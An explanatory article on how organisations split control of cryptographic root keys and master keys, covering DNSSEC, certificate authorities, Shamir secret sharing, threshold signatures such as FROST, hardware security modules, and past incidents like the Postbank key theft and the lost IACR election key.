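# Multi-party control of cryptographic root keys and certificate authorities

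## What root keys do and why no one person should control them

A root key is a private cryptographic key at the top of a chain of trust. Software that trusts the root also trusts every website or address whose credentials lead back to it through one or more signatures. A few root keys support the internet's system of names and the certificates behind secure websites, and master keys play a similar role in card payments. Anyone able to use such a key can produce forgeries that computers around the world accept as genuine, so the organisations that keep these keys divide control of them among several people. The same methods could also protect trained AI models, which anyone with a copy can run.

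### Keys, signatures and chains of trust

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Both are very large numbers linked by a mathematical relation. The scheme is secure only as long as no practical computer can derive the private key from the public one.

To sign a document, the key owner's software reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) gives three uses for such signatures: detecting unauthorised changes, authenticating the signer, and giving the recipient evidence to show to a third party.

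A valid signature shows that somebody applied the private key to exactly the data signed, but not that the owner did. A signature made by a thief or by an employee acting under threat looks the same as a legitimate one.

A public key is only a number, so whoever receives one needs a way to learn whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given domain name or other identity, and the organisation that signs it is a certificate authority (CA). Checking the certificate requires the CA's own public key, which may have a certificate from another signer, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at a trust anchor, a public key or certificate that software accepts without further proof. In a technical note on how the trust anchor for the internet's naming system is distributed to the public, Abley writes that trust in an anchor is "assumed and not derived". The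 makers of browsers and operating systems usually build the anchors into their software.

Software has no higher key against which to check the root key. It may detect a false signature lower in the chain because that signature does not lead back to the root, but a false signature made with the root key itself passes every check.

### Three systems that depend on a few keys

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses. Its original design gave users no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so a set of extensions called DNSSEC adds signatures. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, Austein and colleagues, 2005) traces the chain of checks for the name "www.example". A resolver, the program that looks up names for a user, starts with the public key of the DNS root. It uses that key to check a signed root record, which contains a hash of a key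 belonging to "example". The key that matches the hash authenticates the other keys of "example", and one of those signs the record for "www.example".

The root uses two keys. The key signing key (KSK) signs the zone signing key (ZSK), which signs the root's records. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds the KSK, and the company Verisign holds the ZSK. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes the KSK as the single trust anchor of the whole system. A thief who had the KSK could sign their own ZSK, use it to sign false records for .com or any other top-level domain, and send victims to false addresses with every DNSSEC check passing. The thief would still have to deliver the forged answers, for instance by controlling part of the network between the victims and the real servers.

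Web certificates work the same way, but with many roots instead of one. Browsers and operating systems carry lists of root certificates from many CAs, and normally any CA on the list can certify any domain. Someone who stole one of these root keys could therefore create a certificate for any bank or mail provider and, if they could also intercept a victim's connection, read and alter traffic that the browser marks as secure. Let's Encrypt (2020), a CA that was then issuing 1.5 million certificates a day, explains that a CA must keep its root key offline because the root is widely trusted and long-lived. The root key signs a handful of intermediate certificates, and the keys of those intermediates sign the certificates issued to websites each day.

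The master keys of payment networks are mostly symmetric, meaning that one secret value both locks and unlocks data and there is no public half. A bank uses such a key to protect customers' PINs and the many working keys beneath it, so a thief who obtained it could unlock those working keys and use them to forge card data or recover PINs. Although there is no signature chain, a master key concentrates power in a similar way to a root signing key.

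### Who or what might misuse the key

The theft of a master key from South Africa's Postbank shows the damage corrupt insiders can do. According to *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (Schneier, 2020), someone printed the key unencrypted at an old data centre in Pretoria, and employees then took it. The 36-digit key let its holder read and rewrite account balances and change the data on any of 12 million cards. Finextra dates the printing to 2018 and counts over 25,000 fraudulent transactions, mostly on the cards of people receiving social benefits. The thieves took $3.2 million, and replacing the cards would cost an estimated $58 million. Both accounts rely on internal bank documents obtained by the *Sunday Times* of South Africa, and both blame more than one employee. Once the whole key was on paper, rules about how staff should use it no longer gave any protection.

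Organisations respond to this threat by screening people and by requiring several of them to act together. In ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), candidates for trusted roles must pass checks of past employment, references and, where the law allows, credit records, and the operator repeats the checks at least every five years. The statement also estimates that if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance that a group could collude to misuse the key is below one in a million. Switching on the device that holds the key takes three of seven officers. At a 5% rate, the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.4%, or one in 266. The attack would also need dishonest people in several other roles, and multiplying those chances together gives the much smaller figure.

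The calculation is binomial, so it assumes each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's. That assumption is reasonable for private greed but poor for the other ways a holder can fail.

Coercion is one reason no one person should control a root key. An honest employee may misuse the key because of a threat to their family or an order from a government, and no background check would have found anything. Spreading control among holders in several places helps, because the coercer has to reach more of them. It helps less if one court or police force has power over them all.

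An outsider who takes over an insider's computer can act with that insider's permissions without bribing or threatening anyone, and the insider may not notice. Requiring two approvers on separate machines does not prevent this if the same administrator account manages both machines, because an attacker who captures that account can give both approvals. The attacker may also sign with the key without removing it from where it is stored, as happened at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011.

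Losing a root key differs from having it compromised, because loss alone does not give anyone else the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) treats the two separately for the DNS root key. (IANA is the set of registry functions that the ICANN affiliate runs.) Causes of loss include the catastrophic failure of every device holding the key and the failure of all backups. Theft of equipment appears under both headings, because it can deprive the owner of the key and give it to someone else. After a compromise, the operator still has the old key and can use it to sign the key's own revocation, but after a loss it cannot, so the people who run resolvers would have to install a new trust anchor by hand.

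The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) suffered such a loss in its 2025 election. It had given each of three trustees a portion of the key material needed to decrypt the result, and required all three to take part. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could compute the outcome (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association ran the vote again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025), this time letting any two of the three trustees decrypt the result.

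That change allowed two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of being dishonest, all independently. Requiring all three gives a 3% chance of losing the result and about a 0.01% chance of successful collusion. Requiring any two cuts the chance of loss to 0.03% but raises the chance of collusion to 0.7%. These figures are illustrative, but every choice of quorum involves a trade-off between theft and loss, and the right one depends on which would do more harm.

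The hardest case is an organisation whose own leaders are the threat, because they appoint the holders, pay them and write the procedures. At the DNS root, representatives of ICANN and its affiliate make up the body that governs the practice statement, and in an emergency that body can make amendments that take effect on publication. Adding more employees to a quorum does little against leaders who can replace them. ICANN partly addresses this by bringing in outsiders. The IANA page *Trusted Community Representative Roles* describes cryptographic officers from the wider internet community who bring safe-deposit keys to each signing session, use them to release the credentials for signing, and report back to the community on what they saw. Leaders who wanted to misuse the key would need help from some of these people, or would have to get past the locks without them.

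### Dual control and split knowledge

Two rules from banking, dual control and split knowledge, recur in nearly every scheme for sharing control of a key, and people often confuse them. Requirement 3.7.6 of the payment card industry's security standard, as reproduced by SECURITM, defines both. Dual control means at least two people must act together to use a key or perform a key-management task, and no one can use another's password or token. Split knowledge means two or more people hold separate key components, and no component reveals anything about the others or the whole key.

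Dual control requires at least two people to act together, while split knowledge means that no one person knows the whole key. A system can have either without the other. For example, a key may be locked inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without releasing them. If the HSM works only after two officers each insert a card, the key is under dual control, although neither officer knows any part of it. Another key may have been typed into a machine by two officers, each entering a component that the other never saw. Split knowledge holds because nobody knows the whole key, but if one operator can now run the machine alone, the key's use is not under dual control.

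Giving two people the whole key provides neither protection. Either person can act alone, and the key could leak from two places instead of one.

Cutting the key in half is a subtler mistake. A key of 56 bits (binary digits), a length once standard in banking, has 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, about 72 quadrillion. If two custodians each hold 28 of the bits, either one has to guess only the other 28. That leaves 2<sup>28</sup> possibilities, or about 268 million, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. Under the card industry's rule, a key "simply split into two parts" does not comply. Proper components are each as long as the key and look random, so holding one leaves every possible key as likely as before. The glossary entry for *split knowledge* from NIST, the US standards institute, extends the idea to schemes in which any *k* of *n* shares rebuild the key. In these schemes, *k*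 − 1 shares must reveal nothing about the key except possibly its length.

A custodian cannot give back knowledge of a key component the way they could return a metal key. If two of three components are enough to rebuild a key, a custodian who once held component A must never receive B or C, even years after giving A up. The card industry's guidance uses this example. A bank therefore has to keep track of everyone who has ever seen each component, as well as who holds it now.

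### Obtaining, activating and using a key

Neither rule covers who decides what the key signs. Two honest officers can insert their cards, activate a well-protected key and sign a forgery that somebody slipped into the queue. Anyone assessing a key therefore needs to ask separately who can obtain it, who can activate it, and who decides what it signs.

At the DNS root, different people control recovery of the KSK, its activation, and what it signs. Recovering a usable copy from backup requires five of the seven people who hold recovery shares, along with others who control access to the encrypted copy. Activating the key in its HSM requires three of seven officers, plus the people who open the room and the safes. Verisign generates the ZSK and sends the public part to ICANN's affiliate, which authenticates it before signing it with the KSK. ICANN bars anyone with a role in multi-party access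 to the KSK from holding such a role for the ZSK. The separation is not symmetrical, however, because people who gained full control of the KSK could sign a substitute ZSK without needing Verisign's key.

A second person protects the decision about what to sign only if that person can see and understand what is being signed. NIST's glossary defines *dual authorization* as requiring two people "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. An officer who turns a key on cue but has no way to check the data on the screen does not meet this definition, even though two people are present.

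Because all of these controls can fail, some systems add a fourth safeguard, public detection afterwards. Certificate Transparency is a system of public append-only logs in which CAs and others record certificates. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. These logs can expose misuse by a thief, a coerced officer or a CA's own management, because the person searching does not have to trust any of them. Searching cannot undo harm already done, and it works only where what the key produces becomes public. A payment master key is used in private, so the first sign of its misuse may be missing money.

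The loss of a key is also likely to be noticed sooner than the copying of one. IANA expects to discover the loss of the DNS root key no later than the next session that needs it. A copied key has no such deadline for discovery, because the original still works.

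## Splitting a key among several people

The way an owner splits a key affects how well it resists theft and loss. The oldest method requires every piece, while later methods let an organisation choose how many pieces are enough.

### XOR components

XOR ("exclusive or") compares two strings of bits position by position, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. To split the four-bit key 1011 into three components, a machine picks two at random, say 0110 and 1100, and XORs both with the key to get the third, 0001. XORing all three components gives back 1011.

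Someone who holds the first two components can compute their XOR, 1010. The missing component could still be any of the 16 four-bit strings, and each would produce a different key, so all 16 keys remain equally likely. The same is true of any other pair.

Banks often assemble payment master keys this way from components printed on paper. The method can also create a new key. Each custodian supplies a random component without seeing the other components, and the resulting key is random even if only one custodian's component was truly random.

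The drawback is that one lost component destroys the key. An organisation could instead split the key separately for each group that should be able to rebuild it. If any three of five people should be enough, there are ten such groups, and each person must keep six components. The numbers grow quickly. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, quotes a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Separate XOR splits would be just as unwieldy, since eleven people form 462 groups of six and each person belongs to 252 of them.

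### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's solution gives each person a single number, however many groups there are. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *m* points determine a polynomial curve of degree *m* − 1. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value, then gives each holder one other point on the curve as a key share. George Blakley independently published a different and somewhat less efficient threshold scheme in the same year as Shamir.

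The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a prime, which means dividing every result by the prime and keeping the remainder. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of holders. For a small example, take the prime 97, the secret 42, and a rule that any three of five holders can recover it. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, 17 and 5, and forms the polynomial

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*² (mod 97).

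The five shares are the values of *f* at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. Holder 3's share, for instance, is 41, because 42 + 51 + 45 = 138 and subtracting 97 leaves 41.

To recover the secret, the holders multiply their shares by fixed numbers and add the results. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part. For holders 1, 2 and 3 they are 3, −3 and 1, because with those values the *x* and *x*² terms cancel and leave the constant. The sum is

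3·64 − 3·96 + 41 = −55 ≡ 42 (mod 97),

where ≡ means "equal apart from multiples of 97". Holders 3, 4 and 5 use the multipliers 10, −15 and 6. They get 410 − 1,395 + 348 = −637, which is also 42 modulo 97.

Holders 1 and 2 cannot find the secret alone. They know that it equals 3·64 − 3·96 plus holder 3's share, which simplifies to holder 3's share plus 1. Since that share could be anything from 0 to 96, so could the secret. If the secret were 7, for example, the polynomial 7 + 21*x* + 36*x*² would give holders 1 and 2 exactly the shares they have. Each possible secret has one such polynomial, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any of them. Two shares therefore reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power the holders have.

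A share is no larger than the secret, and the dealer can create shares for new holders without changing the old ones. The dealer can also give some people more than one share. Shamir imagines a company where signing a cheque takes any three shares, and each executive has one share, each vice-president has two and the president has three. The president can then sign alone, so the number of shares required can be greater than the number of people required.

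### Choosing the quorum

Shamir recommends setting *n* = 2*m* − 1, as in the 3-of-5 example. The owner can then recover the key after losing *m* − 1 shares, but a thief who has seen *m* − 1 of the remaining shares cannot. Other choices favour either availability or secrecy.

Consider seven holders, each with a 10% chance of being unavailable when the organisation needs the key and a 1% chance of being corrupt. Under a 3-of-7 rule, the organisation is locked out if at least five are unavailable. Assuming that the holders are independent, the probability is

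21(0.1)<sup>5</sup>(0.9)<sup>2</sup> + 7(0.1)<sup>6</sup>(0.9) + (0.1)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.018%.

A corrupt group needs at least three members to rebuild the key. The probability of such a group, calculated in the same way, is about 0.0034%. The table compares this rule with others for the same seven people.

| Shares required | Chance of too few available holders | Chance of enough corrupt holders |
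|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 1 in 156,000 | 1 in 490 |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 480 million |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 1.9 | 1 in 100 trillion |

Raising the quorum by one makes collusion at least 60 times less likely but a lockout many times more likely. If all seven holders were required, as with XOR components, the organisation would fail to assemble the key about half the time. Being locked out for a day matters less than a permanent loss, because the organisation could usually wait for an absent holder to return.

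These small probabilities depend heavily on the holders' failures being independent. A 1% chance that a travel ban or a flood keeps all seven holders away at once would raise the chance of a lockout under the 3-of-7 rule from 0.018% to just over 1%. If one administrator manages the computers on which three holders keep their shares, and has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the risk of theft also rises to about 1%, roughly 300 times the calculated figure. Adding more holders would not reduce either risk if the new holders were exposed to the same event. Thieves exploited a shared weakness of this kind in 2025, when they deceived several signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit through one compromised interface.

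### The cryptologists' lost election

The failed 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research shows the risk of requiring every piece of a key. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, using Helios, an open-source system that encrypts ballots and adds up the votes without decrypting them individually. Helios could not decrypt the totals without all three trustees' private keys, so the keys worked like XOR components.

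The trustee who lost his key was Moti Yung. The association's statement, reproduced in Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It says the three-trustee rule was there to stop any two trustees from decrypting the result or individual votes on their own. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptologists had apparently judged collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

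The software also limited their choice. Helios did not then support a rule such as two of three, although the mathematics had been known for decades, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025). Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the *New York Times* that "managing secret keys is the hardest part of this", according to Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*.

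The association kept the same candidates and electoral roll for the repeat vote. It changed the threshold to 2-of-3 and promised written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him.

A commenter on Schneier's account of the episode proposed five trustees and a threshold of three. Two trustees still could not have colluded successfully, and the election would have survived the loss of two keys. At the illustrative rates used earlier for this election (1% for a lost key, 5% for dishonesty), the chance of losing the result would be about 0.001% and the chance of successful collusion about 0.12%. Both figures are lower than for two of three, but the association would have to find two more trustworthy people.

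### Dishonest dealers, false shares and old shares

Shamir's proof covers a thief who obtains too few shares, but not a dishonest dealer, who knows the whole secret and can keep a copy. A dealer could also hand out shares that do not lie on one curve, so that different groups of three would rebuild different keys. The holders might discover this only years later, when they need the backup.

A dishonest holder can also submit a false share. If holder 3 in the example submits 42 instead of the true share, 41, the group calculates the secret as 43. Holder 3 knows that this is one too high, so only holder 3 learns the correct secret.

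Verifiable secret sharing lets holders detect bad shares. In one common version, the dealer publishes a disguised copy, called a commitment, of each number in the polynomial. The commitments for the example can be powers of 16 modulo 389, because those powers repeat every 97 steps and so match arithmetic modulo 97. The dealer publishes 16<sup>42</sup>, 16<sup>17</sup> and 16<sup>5</sup>, which come to 25, 370 and 221.

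Holder 1 calculates 16<sup>64</sup> and gets 55. Multiplying the three commitments also gives 55, because multiplying powers adds their exponents and 42 + 17 + 5 = 64. The share is therefore correct. Other holders do a similar check with their own value of *x*, and anyone can later use the commitments to test a share that a holder submits.

With numbers this small, an attacker could find the secret by trying powers of 16 until one gave 25. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows a practical way to work back from the power to the exponent with an ordinary computer. The secrecy of the key now depends on that problem staying hard, an assumption Shamir's original scheme doesn't need. Verification also cannot show whether the dealer has kept a copy of the key.

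A thief could also steal one share a year and, after three years, have the three needed to recover the secret. Shamir suggests regularly replacing the shares without changing the secret, by adding a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. Adding 10*x* + 2*x*² to the example changes the shares from 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58 to 76, 27, 89, 68 and 61. Any three of the new shares still give 42, but the old shares of holders 1 and 2 combined with the new share of holder 3 give 90. The thief would therefore have to steal three shares between one replacement and the next.

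Refreshing also helps when a departing custodian remembers a share, since that share will not work with the new ones. But the holders have to destroy the old shares, because any three old shares still produce the secret.

The last weakness is that the whole key exists in one place when the holders rebuild it. In Shamir's cheque-signing company, three executives insert magnetic cards into a device that rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir notes that the device contains no secret between signings and so needs no protection against inspection. But a device that has been tampered with could save a copy of the key during a signing, and a thief with that copy could sign cheques without any of the executives. Some hardware security modules reduce this risk by using shares stored on smart cards to rebuild the key inside a tamper-resistant case, but then everyone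 has to trust the module.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature lets a group sign without reassembling the key. Each holder uses a share to compute part of the signature, and somebody combines the parts. The whole key does not exist in any one place, even during signing. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes such schemes as a way to decentralise trust in the creation, storage and use of keys.

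The method is easiest to see with Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. To sign a message, the owner of a private key *s* picks a fresh random number *k*, called a nonce. Software hashes the message together with public values, including one derived from the nonce, to get a number *c*. The main part of the signature is then

*z* = *k* + *c*·*s*.

This formula only adds and multiplies, so holders of Shamir shares can divide the work. Return to the secret 42 and holders 1, 2 and 3, whose multipliers are 3, −3 and 1. Suppose that their nonces are 10, 20 and 30, and that *c* is 2. Working modulo 97, each holder adds their nonce to *c* times their multiplier times their share:

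- Holder 1 gets 10 + 2·3·64 ≡ 6.
- Holder 2 gets 20 − 2·3·96 ≡ 26.
- Holder 3 gets 30 + 2·41 ≡ 15.

These add up to 47, and nobody had to reveal a share to compute them. A single person with the whole key and the combined nonce of 60 would get the same result, since 60 + 2·42 = 144, which is 47 modulo 97.

The nonces must never repeat. If holder 1 reused the nonce 10 when *c* was 3, the result would be 4, compared with 6 before. An observer could subtract 6 from 4, find that three times the share is −2 modulo 97, and conclude that the share is 64.

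Threshold signing adds little protection if one dealer creates the key and sees all of it. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every participant act as one. Each participant picks a random polynomial, sends every other participant one point on it, and publishes commitments so that the others can check their points. Each participant then adds the points received to their own to form their share. The group's private key is the sum of the polynomials' constant terms. If five participants choose constant terms of 12, 80, 33, 5 and 9, and the arithmetic is modulo 97, the key is 42, but none of them knows it. They can compute the matching public key from the commitments.

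### How FROST works

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify a practical version of this method in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, published as RFC 9591. A coordinator passes messages among the signers and combines their work but needs no share of the key. Before signing, each signer has a Shamir share, and the coordinator has the group's public key and a public value for checking each signer's contributions. Signing then takes two rounds.

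1. **Commitment.** Each signer generates two secret nonces from fresh random data mixed with their key share. They send the coordinator a public commitment to each nonce.
2. **Signing.** The coordinator sends the message and the full list of commitments to every chosen signer. Each signer checks that their own commitments are on the list. They hash the group's public key, the message and the list to get a "binding factor", and multiply the second nonce by it. The signer then computes a signature share in much the same way as in the small example, returns it and deletes both nonces.
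3. **Combination.** The coordinator adds up the signature shares, checks the result against the group's public key and publishes the signature.

The binding factor ties each signature share to one message and one set of commitments. This prevents a forgery attack that worked on earlier threshold Schnorr schemes.

The resulting signature looks like an ordinary signature by one person, so existing software can check it without changes. For example, FROST can produce signatures that standard Ed25519 software accepts. The resemblance also means outsiders cannot tell from the signature which holders took part, or whether the organisation divided the key at all.

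One uncooperative signer can stop a signing session by refusing to answer or by sending a false signature share. The coordinator can identify whoever sent a false share, and the application can exclude that person and start again. With a 3-of-5 rule, the group can finish as long as three honest signers remain available. If dishonest people hold three key shares, they can sign anything.

The coordinator also chooses the message that the signers receive. Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to check whether a message is acceptable, so signers who approve every message give little protection against a dishonest coordinator. Distributed key generation is also out of scope for the RFC, although an appendix describes the simpler method with a trusted dealer.

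### Flaws in wallets and work on common specifications

Cryptocurrency companies were early users of threshold signatures, and researchers have found serious mistakes in their software. In August 2023 the wallet technology company Fireblocks announced a group of flaws that it named BitForge and said affected more than 15 wallet providers. Software based on two published protocols did not require participants to prove mathematically that certain values were well formed before others used them, which allowed an attacker to extract the entire private key. Wallets based on a third protocol handled failed signatures differently from the original paper, and each failure could reveal part of the key.

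Fireblocks had a commercial interest in the announcement, since its own protocols were unaffected, but it confirmed the attacks on major open-source implementations and built a working demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover ‘BitForge’ vulnerability affecting multiple crypto wallets* (2023) reported that Coinbase, Zengo and Binance had fixed their wallets after a 90-day disclosure period.

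Implementations of distributed key generation had a different flaw, which affected some wallets based on FROST. It let a single malicious participant secretly raise the number of shares needed to use the key. The security company Trail of Bits noticed the flaw while reviewing code for a client called Chainflip, and described it in *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024). The final curve is the sum of everyone's curves, so one curve of higher degree raises the degree of the total. In a 3-of-5 group, a curve of degree five would mean that rebuilding the key took six shares when only five existed. The attacker would not learn the key, but signatures could fail after customers had already deposited money. Participants can prevent this by checking that everyone publishes the right number of commitments.

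These flaws arose in the extra steps that let people who distrust one another compute together, not in Shamir's mathematics. Those steps are much harder to implement than XOR or a simple Shamir backup.

Careful public specifications and tested code could make such errors less common. NIST began a formal call for threshold schemes in January 2026. The call covers signing, encryption and key generation, and each full submission must include a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST aims to build reference material for future recommendations, so accepting a submission does not make it a standard.

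Teams first had to present their plans in one of three preview rounds. By the end of the third round, on 13 October 2026, NIST had received 60 written previews, including one for FROST. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) lists October 2026 as the planned month for full submissions, but NIST later decided to confirm the deadlines only after the last preview talks.

Many of the proposals address a limitation of FROST. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a Schnorr private key from the public key, no matter how many people share the private key. Teams called Mithril, Quorus and TALUS are proposing threshold versions of ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard meant to resist such computers. After full submissions arrive, NIST plans a period of public analysis to assess how secure and practical the schemes are.

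## Hardware security modules and their limits

Threshold signing avoids putting a whole key in one device. Most certificate authorities and the operator of the DNS root instead keep the whole key in a hardware security module (HSM) and control who can switch the module on. An HSM is a small computer in a protective case, sold as a card that fits inside a server or as a separate unit. Someone who controls the computer connected to the HSM can ask it for signatures but should not be able to read the key.

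### From key generation to signature

An operator commands the HSM to create a key pair. The device takes random data from its built-in generator, computes the two keys and outputs the public one. It marks the private key as non-exportable, so no command will return it in readable form.

To sign something, the operators connect the HSM to a host computer and present smartcards or similar tokens, usually with a PIN for each. Under a 3-of-7 rule, the HSM opens a session once it has accepted three valid credentials. A program on the host then sends a signing command with a reference to the key, the name of the algorithm and the data, which is often just a hash. The HSM checks that the session may use the key and that the key's settings allow signing. It then computes and returns the signature, which the host can check with the public key. Once the operators log out, the HSM refuses further requests.

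In most set-ups the quorum approves a session rather than each signature, so the host could send any number of signing commands while the session is open.

### Login cards and key-share cards

Some HSM smartcards only prove that their holders may use the device, while others carry shares of a key. The Keyper, which held the DNS root key from 2010, had both kinds, as ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains. Its operator cards put the device online so that a laptop could send it signing requests. A thief with a quorum of those cards would still have needed the HSM, because nothing on them could rebuild the signing key. The storage master key cards carried shares of the key that decrypted backups. A thief with enough of these cards and a copy of the backup could have loaded the signing key into another Keyper.

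The two kinds are easy to confuse because some HSMs also split the login secret into shares. Holders whose shares combine into a password still need the device, while holders whose shares combine into a key that decrypts a backup need only the backup.

The root's new HSM, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, has four types of credential. Crypto officer credentials allow the use of keys, security officer credentials allow administration, and audit credentials open the logs. Domain credentials link devices so that they can copy keys to one another. ICANN planned to give every holder a full set of all four, without changing the quorums for activating and recovering the key. Separating activation from recovery therefore depends less on card type than it did with the Keyper, and more on quorums and locked boxes.

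The Luna also uses one domain key for both authorisation and backup, so the root operator's two sites have identical login credentials. ICANN accepted this because each officer's safe-deposit key still opens a box at only one site.

### Backups and cloning

Operators need copies of a key in case an HSM breaks or erases itself. In one method, called wrapping, the HSM encrypts the private key under a second key, the wrapping key, and outputs the result. The Keyper stored its wrapped backups on smartcards. Anyone who copies a wrapped backup still needs the wrapping key to recover the private key, so the backup's security depends on protecting the wrapping key.

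The Luna instead clones the key through an encrypted transfer to a dedicated backup HSM, and operators need both crypto officer and domain credentials to start the copy. The sending device must be able to distinguish a genuine HSM from an imitation. *Unwrapping the Chrysalis* (Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch, 2004) describes taking apart an early Luna token, impersonating one in the cloning protocol and extracting private keys in readable form. That token was two decades older than the root's new devices, so the attack is not evidence of a flaw in them. But any HSM that can clone a "non-exportable" key must contain code that sends the key out, and that code needs as much scrutiny as the physical case.

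### Tamper response and certification

Many HSMs erase their keys when someone tries to open them. IBM's early 3848 held its master keys in battery-powered memory and cut the power if anyone opened the equipment (Bond and Anderson, *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, 2001). A dead battery can also erase the keys. ICANN's *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (2015) gave the batteries in the root's HSMs an expected shelf life of 10 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed only the first five.

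The US standard FIPS 140-3 sets four levels of security for devices and software that handle keys, and laboratories test products against it. The table shows the main differences between the top two levels for hardware. It is based on ICANN's comparison, which relied partly on a draft because the final requirements are in ISO standards that cannot be reproduced.

| Area | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
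| Logging in | The device identifies each operator | Each operator needs more than one kind of proof |
| Opening the case | Hard, opaque case or coating; covers and doors trigger erasure | Circuits detect tampering with the module and erase keys |
| Extreme temperature or voltage | Protection or testing | Protection |
| Deliberately induced faults | No specific requirement | Protection |
| Leaks through power use or radio emissions | Review of the maker's documents | Tests of the protection |

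The requirements on leaks are mandatory only for single-chip devices.

The DNS root's rules used to require a Level 4 HSM under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* says both root operators have changed their rules to allow Level 3 under FIPS 140-3, which gives them more vendors to choose from. According to the 2024 plan, the main physical protection they gave up is active tamper monitoring, which can erase a key even when the HSM is switched off. This monitoring needs constant power, and ICANN considered the batteries that supply it a possible single point of failure.

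ICANN also argued that it would respond to a physical break-in the same way whether the device met Level 3 or Level 4. This is reasonable for what staff would do after discovering a break-in, but it leaves out the time before they discover it. In that time, a Level 4 device might erase the key before a thief could extract it, while a Level 3 device switched off in a safe might not. The root operator relies on its safes, alarms and cameras to compensate for the weaker protection of a Level 3 device.

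Much of what protects a key is outside the scope of a FIPS 140-3 certificate. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists some of the omissions: the program that sends commands, the controls on access to it, the people who hold the cards, and the ceremony that created the keys. A certificate also covers only one firmware version in one configuration, so an operator who installs an urgent security fix may have to run uncertified firmware until the new version is certified.

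### Valid commands and harmful requests

An HSM can check that a command has the right format and comes from an authorised session. It usually cannot check whether a domain's owner asked for a certificate, or whether a hash came from a real or forged document. The intruder at DigiNotar obtained fraudulent certificates by using keys that were already active in the company's HSMs.

Some devices enforce limits on their use. Bond and Anderson describe machines that sell electricity credit, in which a secure processor tracks the value sold and stops sales at a set limit. This limits the loss if a thief takes the machine, but it does not verify that any particular sale is honest. An HSM for signing certificates could similarly restrict a key to one algorithm or a maximum number of signatures without verifying that each certificate was legitimate.

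The connection to the host matters for the same reason. Bond warned in a separate paper that, without a secure session or a separate physical port, an unauthorised person could insert commands into a session someone else had opened.

Operators can move the decision about what to sign outside the HSM. In *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, van Halderen and van Rijswijk-Deij describe a prototype in which, before the ceremony, staff write a "recipe" that lists every action. A simple program beside the offline HSM then carries out the actions in order, with no decisions left to make. Staff can rehearse the recipe on another machine, and observers can check it in advance. This protects against bad requests only if someone examines the recipe and confirms that the program is running the approved version.

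### Attacks with valid commands

HSMs for banks have had dozens or hundreds of commands, and commands that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. Bond and Anderson showed this with the Visa Security Module, a device from the 1980s that protected customers' PINs. Banks used it to combine two components, carried by different people, into a key for a cash machine, so that no single employee would know the whole key.

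One HSM command created a key component, printed it for a custodian and gave the host an encrypted copy. Another combined two encrypted components with XOR. A programmer could submit the same component twice. XORing any value with itself gives zero (0110 with 0110 gives 0000), so the HSM produced an all-zero cash-machine key. The programmer could then use a third command to encrypt the bank's PIN key under the all-zero key, decrypt it on an ordinary computer and calculate any customer's PIN. The attack required only that one employee could send commands to the HSM, and it defeated the two-person rule without opening the device or learning either component.

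IBM's 4758 processor let a bank give one person permission to load the first part of a key and others permission to add the remaining parts. Even with five custodians, the person who could load the first part and any one of the others could together load a key of their own choosing. Adding custodians therefore did not raise the number of people needed for this attack.

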